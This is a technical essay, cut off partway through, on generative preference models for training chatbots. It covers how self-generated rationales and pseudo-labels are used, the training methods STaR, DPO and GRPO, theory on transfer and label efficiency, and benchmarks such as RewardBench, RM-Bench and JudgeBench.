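# How well generative preference models trained on self-generated data transfer to new prompts, and how few labels they need

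## What a generative preference model is, and what it can generate for its own training

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two responses to a prompt people would prefer. Companies that build chatbots use preference models to rank candidate responses and to train the chatbot to produce higher-ranked responses more often. Most preference models give each response a number. A generative preference model is a language model that gives its prediction as text, often after writing an analysis of both responses. Because it produces text, it can also produce some of its own training data.

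Researchers claim that generative preference models transfer better to prompts unlike those in their training data, and that they need fewer labelled comparisons to reach a given accuracy. If both claims held without qualification, developers could remove much of the human annotation now used in this stage of training. How much they could remove depends on which training data the model generates itself and which still comes from elsewhere.

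### Learning from comparisons

Language models first learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A model ought to know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers.

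People can correct this by writing good responses for the model to imitate. Writing is slow, though, and for some tasks people can recognise a good result but can't produce one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method designed for such tasks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. In some domains people found comparing clips easier than scoring them. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

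For a language model, a labelled comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response somebody preferred. The label is noisy. Ouyang and colleagues screened about 40 contractors before hiring them, and the contractors still agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If two labellers judge independently and each sides with the majority view with probability *q*, then *q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.726, so *q* is about 0.84. Even a perfect model of the majority view would then mispredict a new labeller's choice about one time in six. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors in their model by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

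### The scalar reward model

The standard preference model is a scalar reward model. A developer takes a language model, removes the final layer that produces next-token probabilities, and adds a layer with a single output, *r*(*x*, *y*), the reward of response *y* to prompt *x*. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two rewards into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

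Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Chess players will know the idea from Elo ratings, as Christiano and colleagues remark: the gap between two ratings gives the odds that one player beats the other. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss over a dataset of comparisons, where *y_w* is the response the labeller chose and *y_l* the one the labeller rejected:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

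The loss depends only on the difference between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so a single reward has no meaning by itself. The formula also makes the model rank responses consistently. If response A outscores B and B outscores C, the model must favour A over C, even where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### One pair judged in three ways

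*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes two generative alternatives. An answer-only judge reads the prompt and both responses, then gives its verdict as the next token. A reasoning judge writes an analysis, called a rationale, before giving its verdict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), similarly distinguishes generative models whose judgments developers read from token probabilities from those that write critiques.

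An example from Mahan and colleagues is short enough to follow through all three designs. The prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The correct verdict is A, because the user asked for two species. The numbers in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Model | Output for this pair | Probability that A is better | Log-odds |
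|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | reward 1.2 for A, 0.4 for B | σ(0.8) = 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Answer-only judge | next-token probability 0.57 for "A", 0.38 for "B" | 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning judge | 32 sampled rationales, 26 of them ending in "A" | 26 / 32 = 0.81 | 1.47 |

The scalar reward model's loss on this pair is −log 0.69 = 0.37. With the opposite label it would be −log 0.31 = 1.17, and the training step would be correspondingly larger. The answer-only judge trains on the ordinary next-token loss, −log π(*I* | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂), where π is the model's probability and *I* the correct verdict. That comes to −log 0.57 = 0.56. For a reasoning judge the loss also covers the rationale *z*:

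$$-\log \pi(z\mid x,y_1,y_2)\;-\;\log \pi(I\mid x,y_1,y_2,z)$$

The verdict part of the loss is the answer-only loss, conditioned on the rationale. The rationale part needs a text to imitate, which a plain preference dataset doesn't contain, so self-generated data supplies it.

In the real version of this example, the untrained language model compared A and B on helpfulness, relevance, depth and several other criteria, repeatedly cited B's greater detail, and chose B. After training, its rationale still mentioned that A lacked depth, but the model also counted three species in B and chose A.

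The log-odds column shows how a generative judge can replace a scalar one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) equals the difference between two rewards. Mahan and colleagues can therefore convert any judge's probability into a reward for training a policy, the language model that the preference model is used to improve.

The designs also differ in ways that affect later comparisons. A generative judge reads both responses in one prompt, so its verdict can flip when they swap places, whereas a scalar reward model scores each response separately, so their order doesn't matter. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, therefore trained their answer-only judges on both orders of every pair. A reasoning judge also takes far more compute to run, since each of the 32 votes in the table requires a full written analysis.

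### What "self-generated" covers

Papers use the word "self-generated" for three different things, and they remove different amounts of human input.

A model can write its own rationales while the labels come from outside. Mahan and colleagues sample rationales from the model and train it towards those whose verdict matches the label. With this method, neither people nor a stronger model need to write rationales, but every training comparison still needs a label. The method can therefore reduce the number of labels needed only by extracting more from each one.

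Outside labels can also come from a model. UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in Mahan and colleagues, has about 61,000 pairs labelled by AI feedback. Raychev and colleagues started with pairs of stories from Reddit and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on these labels, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used that judge to relabel other story pairs and trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the new labels, so all the smaller judges were trained to reproduce any systematic error in the large one.

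The model may instead write the responses so that the better one is known in advance. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, generate contrasting responses from unlabelled instructions. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which concerns judges for models that handle images as well as text, injects controlled errors into responses to open-ended questions. For the ocean prompt, a corrupted response might be "Dolphin and camel", and nobody needs to label that pair. The instructions still come from outside, as does the designer's assumption that the alteration makes a response worse. That assumption is safe for a factual error, but it is much harder to construct a pair of competent short stories where readers would reliably prefer the first.

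Finally, the model may produce the preference labels themselves, called pseudo-labels, which training treats as true. Developers often obtain a pseudo-label by sampling several verdicts and taking the most common. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* uses this majority vote for closed-ended questions, then filters the judge's own rationales on the resulting pairs, so a single pipeline can contain all three kinds of data. Pseudo-labelling needs prompts, responses and instructions for judging, but no outside verdict on any pair. It also can't correct an error that the model makes in most of its samples, because the vote selects that error as the label and training then reinforces it.

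All these methods build on what their starting model has already learned. Mahan and colleagues began with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Wang and colleagues with Llama 3 70B Instruct. Mahan and colleagues mention that the developers of the Llama 3 family had already used preference optimisation and separate reward models to train it. "Without human annotations" therefore means that this step adds none, and an unknown share of the judge's skill may still come from earlier annotation.

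### STaR, DPO and GRPO

Three procedures train a better judge from sampled rationales. All three can use the same outside information, one label per comparison. They differ mainly in what they do with rationales that end in the wrong verdict.

*STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), samples a rationale and an answer for every question in a dataset and discards the rationales that lead to a wrong answer. It fine-tunes the model on the rest, then repeats the process with the improved model as the sampler. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model to avoid overfitting. The model would learn nothing from questions it keeps getting wrong, so STaR adds a step called rationalisation. It gives the model the correct answer as a hint, asks for a rationale that leads to it, and deletes the hint from the training example. On CommonsenseQA, a test with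 five options per question, a 6-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 72.5%, against 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned to give answers directly.

Preference judging is a less favourable case because it has only two options. Suppose a judge understands 40% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. It gets 70% right, including 30% by luck, so about 43% of the rationales that pass the filter justify a guess. With five options, the share would be 23%. Zelikman and colleagues say that binary decisions confound their method for this reason. They also tried STaR with majority-vote answers instead of true ones, an early test of pseudo-labels, and it did significantly worse.

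Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the wrong rationales as negative examples. Rafailov and colleagues devised it to train a policy on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They start from the usual objective, which is to maximise reward while staying close to a reference model, and write the reward in terms of the best policy for that objective. The expression includes a term that is very expensive to compute, but the term is the same for both responses, and it cancels because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference. When the model in training is a judge, the "prompt" *q* is the whole comparison, the preferred output *o_w* is a rationale with the right verdict, and the rejected output *o_l* is a rationale with the wrong one:

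$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(o_w\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_w\mid q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(o_l\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_l\mid q)}\right)\right]$$

The constant β controls how strongly the judge is kept close to the reference model π_ref. Each update makes the good output more likely and the bad one less likely, and it is largest where the judge ranks the two in the wrong order. A comparison supplies such a pair only if the samples include both a right and a wrong verdict.

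Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematical problems. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) calls outcome supervision, the model writes a group of *G* outputs for one prompt, each output receives a reward, and the procedure compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

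Training makes outputs with a positive value more likely and those with a negative value less likely, while limiting the size of each step and penalising drift from a reference model. For a judge, the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. If six of eight samples are right, each right one gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so a rare failure weighs more than a common success. When all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every value is zero and only the drift penalty affects the update, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains. The older method PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an additional model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory, though according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) it often requires many more samples per prompt.

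The training procedure can make a large difference to a judge's accuracy. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge in several ways and measured its agreement with the labels of their 32-billion-parameter judge. Agreement was 60.0% before training, 60.7% after STaR, 64.7% after imitation of a larger model's rationales, and 83.2% after GRPO. They tested one setting and do not present the comparison as exhaustive. Still, a failure of STaR is weak evidence against training on self-generated rationales in general.

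In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples, but not the chance that at least one sample was correct. The authors infer that training made the model more often give correct answers it could already produce, and did not improve its underlying ability. The experiments were on mathematics, so they cannot settle whether judges behave the same way. If judges do, labels would mostly bring out judging skill that the starting model already has.

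### The two claims, stated so that evidence can count for or against them

Pan and colleagues state the usual claim, that generative reward models generalise more robustly to out-of-distribution datasets than discriminative ones (their term for models with a scalar output). This is too vague to test because they do not specify what changes between training and test, which scalar model is the baseline, or what data it was trained on. A test would train a generative preference model and a specified baseline from the same language model on the same labelled comparisons, then measure the accuracy of both on comparisons that differ from the training data in a specified way. If the generative model is more accurate, it transfers better than that baseline under that change.

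Test data may differ from training data in the prompts (mathematics instead of general chat, say), in the responses (from another model, or from a policy that has changed during training), or in the preferences of the labellers. Any of these can change without the others. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well scalar reward models transfer to new labellers by leaving one group of labellers out of the training data at a time. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of the labellers left out with 69.6%, a small loss. We cannot infer from this how well the same models would do on unfamiliar prompts.

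The choice of baseline matters as much. Mahan and colleagues summarize their method's advantage on out-of-distribution tasks as 10–45% over Bradley-Terry models, but 2–6% over a language model prompted to judge without any preference training. The larger figure combines any gain from the training with what the starting model could already do. A third possible baseline, a judge trained on the same labels to give only an answer, best isolates the contribution of the rationale.

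Accuracy after the shift is also different from the size of the drop. A judge that falls from 68% to 66% loses less than a scalar model that falls from 74% to 70%, but it is still less accurate on the new prompts.

To say that a generative preference model "needs fewer examples" than a rival is to say that it reaches a target accuracy on a named test set with fewer labelled comparisons. This may be true for one target and false for another, since a model that is more accurate than its rival with 500 labels can be less accurate with 50,000. If the labels are as noisy as those of Ouyang and colleagues, a target above about 84% agreement with individual labellers would make no sense for either model.

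The claim also needs a rule for what counts as an example, because the same dataset can look small or large depending on what is counted. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. These pairs were so correlated that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled them as if they were independent, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one training element. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the number of comparisons grows from 600 to 300,000, but each prompt has 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts grows from 2 to 1,000. Raychev and colleagues turned 21,000 story pairs into 42,000 training examples for their large judge by including each pair in both orders, which added no information about which story readers preferred.

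The natural unit for measuring how much annotation a developer could save is one outside judgement on one pair of responses, reported together with the number of distinct prompts. Swapped orders, sampled rationales and pseudo-labels take computation but do not add to this count. The count should include labels that developers use to choose between versions of a model. For example, if developers train a model without labels but pick the best of several training rounds by its score on a labelled benchmark, they have used that benchmark's labels.

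## Theoretical reasons to expect better transfer, and reasons to doubt it

A scalar reward model and an answer-only judge can start from the same language model and train on the same labels, with almost the same loss. If one transfers better, the cause is probably a difference in their inputs and in how they convert the language model's internal state into a preference. A reasoning judge also writes a rationale, which could separately improve transfer. Pseudo-labels are a separate case because they contain no human judgments.

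### The head start from the pretrained output layer

A language model converts the text it has read into a list of numbers, often several thousand, called its hidden representation *h*. To predict the next token, it multiplies *h* by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the logits determine the probabilities. If *U*_A and *U*_B are the rows for the tokens "A" and "B", an answer-only judge's log-odds for response A are

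$$Z_A - Z_B = \langle U_A - U_B,\; h_{x,y_1,y_2}\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". A scalar reward model with output weights *u* computes something similar:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\langle u,\; h_{x,y_1}-h_{x,y_2}\rangle$$

Both models compute a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden representation, but they start from different weights. Developers usually fill *u* with random numbers, so an untrained scalar reward model does no better than chance. The rows *U*_A and *U*_B come from pretraining, so a capable language model asked which response is better will often be right before it is trained on any labels. The judge also computes *h* from a text that contains both responses, which lets the network compare them directly.

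The usual argument for generative judges rests on this head start. If a model can already judge by accuracy, brevity or obedience to the instructions, labels are needed only to identify which standards people apply. A textbook result in learning theory illustrates how few labels this might take. Suppose one of *N* candidate rules is always right. A learner that discards every rule contradicted by a label needs at most (ln *N* + ln(1/δ))/ε labels to get its error below ε with probability 1 − δ. For 5% error and 95% confidence, that is about 200 labels for a thousand rules and about 340 for a million. By contrast, a new output layer with several thousand free weights can, in the worst case, need labels in proportion to the number of weights.

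These figures indicate only the direction of the effect, because fine-tuning adjusts billions of weights rather than choosing a rule from a list, and because no rule is always right when labellers disagree. The argument also assumes that the model can already apply the right standard. If a taste is absent from the model's training text, the head start may help little.

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) found the pattern that the argument predicts. They trained a scalar reward model and an answer-only judge from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 400,000 pairs from one preference dataset. On held-out pairs from that dataset, the scalar model was 69.3% accurate and the judge 66.8%. On RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons, the judge was 80.0% accurate and the scalar model 74.1%. They think the judge's training task is harder because it must process an instruction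 and two responses in one sequence, and that this variability discourages overfitting. Their experiments do not separate that effect from the head start.

One of their ablations fits the head-start argument rather well. Their full method, GRAM, first trains the model to write both responses of an unlabelled pair, then trains it on preference labels. When the researchers skipped the training on labels and added a cue that forced the model to name a winner, they still described its ranking performance as comparable. This training used no preference labels, so the ability to rank must have come from the unlabelled text or from the starting model, including its earlier preference training.

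### Label smoothing turns the judge's loss into a regularised ranking loss

Wang, Gan and colleagues also derive a link between the two kinds of training. Consider only the tokens "A" and "B", and write *d* for the difference *Z*_A − *Z*_B. The judge's probabilities are then σ(*d*) for A and σ(−*d*) for B. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct verdict towards 1. Label smoothing sets a softer target, 1 − ε for the correct verdict and ε for the wrong one. If A is correct, the loss is

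$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

The logistic function satisfies σ(−*d*) = e^(−*d*) σ(*d*), so log σ(−*d*) = log σ(*d*) − *d*. Substituting this gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(d)+\varepsilon d$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the scalar model's difference between rewards replaced by a difference between logits, *d*. The second term penalises a large gap. Without this penalty, the loss would keep falling as *d* grows, so training would make the judge ever more certain of each training label, including the mistaken ones. The penalty changes the slope of the loss to ε − σ(−*d*), which is zero when σ(*d*) = 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at *d* = ln 9, or about 2.2, and training reduces *d* when it is higher than that.

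A real judge chooses from its whole vocabulary, which adds another term to the loss, −log(π(A) + π(B)). This term only trains the judge to answer with one of the two letters. For the ocean-species pair, where the judge gave "A" a probability of 0.57 and "B" 0.38, the loss of 0.56 splits into 0.51 for ranking and 0.05 for format.

The derivation is correct, but I think it undercuts part of the researchers' explanation for better transfer.

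Wang, Gan and colleagues attribute the scalar model's overfitting partly to the strong signal of the ranking loss, but at ε = 0 the judge minimises the same ranking loss plus the format term. A developer can also apply the label-smoothing penalty to a scalar model by replacing *d* in the formula with the difference between two scalar rewards. The comparison in *GRAM* includes scalar models with frozen parameters and with an added next-token loss, but none with label smoothing.

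Smoothing had a modest measured effect that was not specific to transfer. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised GRAM's accuracy from 82.1% to 83.6% on RewardBench and from 68.4% to 70.6% on held-out pairs from the training dataset. With the 8-billion-parameter model, RewardBench accuracy peaked at 85.1% with ε = 0.1. The researchers chose that value after seeing these results, so RewardBench is not a fully independent test of that value.

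### The rationale as a hidden variable

A reasoning judge has a further possible advantage. Its verdict depends on which rationale it happens to write, and a preference dataset doesn't record any rationale. Statisticians call such an unrecorded quantity a hidden variable. The judge's overall probability for a verdict *I* is a sum over all the rationales it might write:

$$\pi(I\mid x,y_1,y_2)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x,y_1,y_2)\;\pi(I\mid x,y_1,y_2,z)$$

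Nobody can compute this sum exactly because there are too many possible texts, but sampling 32 rationales and counting their verdicts gives an estimate. The ocean-species pair shows how a label affects the sum if we pretend the judge has only three possible rationales, again with invented numbers.

| Rationale | Probability of writing it | Probability of verdict A after it | Contribution to A | Share among samples that end in A |
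|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the species requested | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Compares the amount of detail | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Compares how direct the answers are | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The judge picks A with probability 0.57, although its single most likely rationale usually leads to B. Suppose training keeps only the samples that end in the correct verdict, as STaR does, and the judge learns to write rationales in the proportions shown in the last column. The probability of A then rises to 0.84, even if the judge draws the same conclusions from each rationale as before, because training has made one of its existing rationales less likely and others more likely.

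This is the best theoretical case for transfer through reasoning. Counting the requested items also makes sense when a user asks for three recipes or five synonyms, so a label on the ocean pair could improve verdicts on prompts that share no vocabulary with it. A scalar reward model could learn the same check, but only from its hidden representation, without writing out the steps.

The formula doesn't guarantee any of this. If the judge picks a verdict from the responses alone and then writes a justification, the second factor in the sum is the same for every *z*, so the rationale contributes nothing and the sum equals the probability an answer-only judge would give. Training on the label may also reinforce the wrong rule. The label on the ocean pair fits both counting requested items and penalizing detail, so a judge could learn either one. Penalizing detail would hurt it on a prompt that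 asks for a thorough explanation.

### Rewards read off the response's own probability

The main theoretical result on the other side concerns a different use of a language model's output. A policy trained with DPO implies a reward model of its own:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

An implicit reward model is a language model that scores a response by how much more likely training has made the model to write it. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked why these models often rank unseen responses less accurately than scalar reward models trained with the same data, loss and starting model.

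They first examined a popular explanation, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses while a scalar one only has to recognise them. They proved that an implicit reward model doesn't have to learn this, since it can separate right answers from wrong ones while its chance of producing a right one grows by no more than a constant factor. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter implicit reward model distinguished valid from invalid routes with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, slightly above the scalar model's 98.0%, but generated no valid routes.

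Their own explanation comes from following one small training step. To keep the mathematics manageable, they hold the hidden representations fixed and update only the output layer. A step on a chosen response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻ then changes a scalar model's reward for some other response in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\text{other}},\; h_{y^+}-h_{y^-}\rangle$$

The words of the responses affect the change in reward only through *h*. Since hidden representations tend to encode meaning, a response that means the same as the chosen one gains reward even if it shares no words with it. For an implicit reward model, the change also contains a coefficient for each pair of tokens, one from each response. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match, but it can be negative when they differ and could replace each other, as "yes" and "certainly" could. This is because next-token probabilities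 sum to one, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely.

The result can be proved for single-token responses. Training changes only the rows of the output matrix for tokens that appear as training responses. The rewards of two unseen tokens therefore stay equal throughout training, and accuracy on them is exactly 50%. The scalar model can do better wherever the hidden representations separate good responses from bad ones in the same way as in training.

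In a small experiment with full-length responses, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four sentences of agreement over four of disagreement, then tested the models on paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope". Scalar models got every paraphrased pair right, while implicit reward models got only about 2% right. That is far below chance, as negative coefficients would produce.

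*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a smaller gap on ordinary preference data. Across five distribution shifts, the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. Scalar models beat it in 52% of the comparisons on familiar data and 95% on unfamiliar data. Two further tests changed the prompts and the responses separately. The first trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The second kept the prompts but used responses from a different language model. The implicit model did worse in both tests.

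### Why these results don't carry over to written judges

An implicit reward model and a generative judge both use next-token probabilities, but for different tokens. The implicit model's reward is the probability of the response, whereas a judge takes the response as input and its preference is the probability of a verdict such as "A" or "Yes". The theorem about unseen tokens does not apply to verdict tokens, because they are the same in training and testing, however unusual the response is.

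Razin and colleagues checked this in their appendices. Their generative judge reads one response at a time, and its reward is the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the response is correct. They show that its training steps, like those of a scalar model, depend on responses mainly through hidden representations. They then trained all three designs from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 2,000 response pairs from general chat or 1,000 from mathematics. The table gives average accuracies.

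| Training data | Test data | Scalar reward model | Implicit reward model | Yes/No judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Chat | Same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% | 66.6% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% | 91.8% |
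| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% | 56.3% |

The judge behaves much like the scalar model. After training on chat, the two score within a point of each other under both kinds of shift. After training on mathematics, the judge is better on chat and code but worse on the other mathematics benchmark. Each test set had only about 200 pairs, so differences of a few points deserve little weight. Still, these results count somewhat against the claim that generative judges transfer better in general. They also suggest that the advantage in *GRAM* may depend on something the Yes/No judge lacks, perhaps having both responses in its input.

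The implicit reward model's weakness is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Of the three designs, it did worst on reworded chat but best, by about ten points, on the move from chat to mathematics and code, though both tests count as "out-of-distribution". Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Lin and colleagues found no such advantage, but they trained and tested on chat, instructions and summaries and did not study code or reasoning tasks.

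None of these experiments included a reasoning judge, because Razin and colleagues left out written reasoning for simplicity. A rationale is a long string of output tokens, and DPO on rationales raises the probability of particular wordings. The sensitivity to tokens that hurts implicit reward models could therefore affect the rationale, though not the verdict. The current theory doesn't establish whether this happens.

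### What a model's own labels can add

Pseudo-labels face a limit that no choice of architecture removes. A model computes a pseudo-label *Ỹ* from the pair of responses, its own weights and some random numbers. If *Y* is the preference that people would express, then

$$I(Y;\tilde Y\mid \text{pair},\text{weights})=0$$

where *I* here stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Anyone who already has the pair and the model learns nothing more about people's preferences from the pseudo-label. A thousand pseudo-labels don't change this.

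Training on them can still improve the model, because a model doesn't always act on what it has learned. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024)

 calls one such process sharpening. Sharpening shifts a model towards the responses it is already more certain of, as measured by a "self-reward" that the model computes for itself. It helps only if that certainty goes together with quality. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* treats this as an empirical matter: nothing guarantees it in advance, though earlier successes with self-improvement are strong evidence that it often holds. For a judge, a natural self-reward is the share of its sampled verdicts that agree. Training on the majority verdict makes the judge give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise reach only by voting.

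A second line of theory asks when training on pseudo-labels corrects their errors. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, study classifiers and call two examples neighbours if small alterations can make them overlap. Their main condition, expansion, requires that any small set *V* of examples from a class has a neighbourhood *N*(*V*) that is larger by a factor *c* > 1:

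$$P_i(N(V))\ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

Here *P_i* is the probability of a set within class *i*. A second condition, separation, requires that neighbours rarely belong to different classes. Training must also penalise the model for giving neighbours different answers.

Suppose the pseudo-labels are wrong for 10% of a class and *c* is 4. The neighbourhood of the mistaken examples then covers at least 40% of the class, so it includes correctly labelled examples that make up at least 30% of the class. A model that must treat neighbours alike has to disagree with the pseudo-labels on either the mistaken 10% or the correct 30%. It disagrees with fewer labels if it rejects the mistaken ones, so training tends to remove the errors. Wei and colleagues prove that under their conditions the new model reaches high accuracy on the true labels, which helps explain why it often beats the model that labelled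 its data.

Preference data fit these conditions poorly. A pair and its paraphrase could count as neighbours, but so could two pairs that differ only in whether they say "shark" or "camel", and that change reverses the preference. The theory also assumes one true label per example, but labellers often disagree. Expansion also fails when a judge's errors fill an isolated region. If the judge misjudges all poetry, paraphrases of those pairs are still pairs of poems, so there are no correctly labelled neighbours to help correct the errors. Wei and colleagues checked expansion on generated images, not on text.

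Their result for learning without any labels illustrates the information limit. Under similar conditions, a model can sort examples into the right classes, but without knowing which name belongs to which class. Applied to preferences, it could separate the better responses from the worse ones without knowing which group is which. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as a few labels or the starting model's earlier training. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes one setting where a small number of labels, proportional to *d* (in practice the dimension of the data), is enough to train a first labeller good enough for self-training to build on. Such results rest on strong assumptions about the data. Another analysis in the survey assumes noise-free labels and examples from two Gaussian distributions, which is very different from people comparing essays.

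### When a majority vote makes things worse

Majority voting shows the promise and the limit of pseudo-labels in a few lines of arithmetic. Take a judge that is right 70% of the time on every pair, and draw nine independent verdicts. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{9-k}\approx 0.90$$

Training on these votes would give the judge labels that are much better than its own single verdicts, with no outside help.

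A second judge's single verdicts could also be right 70% of the time overall, but 80% of the time on three quarters of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest. Both judges would get the same score on a test that reports only average accuracy, but voting affects them very differently.

| Number of votes | Even judge, all pairs | Uneven judge, all pairs | Uneven judge, hard quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
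| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 27% |
| 101 | over 99% | 76% | 2% |

For the uneven judge, nine votes raise accuracy to 98% on the easy pairs and lower it to 27% on the hard ones. Overall accuracy peaks at about eleven votes and then declines towards 75%, the share of pairs on which the judge is right more often than not. The votes are independent samples in both cases, but on a hard pair each sample is more likely to be wrong than right.

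Repeating the procedure has a similar effect. Suppose the uneven judge trains on its nine-vote labels until a single verdict is as accurate as those labels, then relabels the pairs with another vote of nine. Label accuracy falls from 27% to 6% on the hard quarter and from 80% to 77% overall. The judge's samples now agree more often, so a developer who tracked only that agreement would think the judge was improving.

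A developer could keep only the pairs on which all nine votes agree. In this example those labels are about 98% accurate, but they cover only a tenth of the pairs, and the share of hard pairs falls from 25% to 2.5%. The filter avoids most of the damage by removing the pairs on which the judge most needs correction. The developer can't identify those pairs from the votes alone either, because the majority in a six-to-three split may be right or wrong, and only an outside label would show which.

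## Benchmarks of transfer, and what comparisons of released models show

Theory does not settle how well generative judges transfer, so researchers have to test this on labelled comparisons. Most use public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts and responses with labels for the better responses. Benchmarks measure static accuracy, which is how often a preference model agrees with those labels. They do not directly measure how useful the model is for training a policy. Each benchmark tests a different mix of the three changes set out earlier, in prompts, responses and preferences.

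### What the six main benchmarks change

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 pairs of responses, largely from existing datasets. Most of the pairs involve kinds of prompt that would be unfamiliar to a preference model trained on everyday chat, such as trick questions, requests that a chatbot should refuse, mathematics, and code in six programming languages. The response writers also vary, and sometimes knowing who wrote each response is enough to pick the preferred one. In the 100 easiest chat pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every preferred response and the much weaker Alpaca 7B wrote every rejected one, so a model could get all of these right by recognising GPT-4's style.

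*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removed that clue by having GPT-4o write almost all the responses, both correct and incorrect. One incorrect answer about Schrödinger's cat differs from the correct one by a single word, "entanglement" instead of "superposition". Each of the 1,327 prompts has three correct and three incorrect responses: a short one, a long one, and a long one with headings and lists. Pairing each correct response with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the hard comparisons, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading scalar reward model of the time, scored 70.1% overall but 46.6% on the hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

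*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) also takes both answers in a pair from the same model, but uses harder questions. GPT-4o answered exam, logic, mathematics and programming questions several times each. The researchers kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired right answers with wrong ones to make 350 pairs. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

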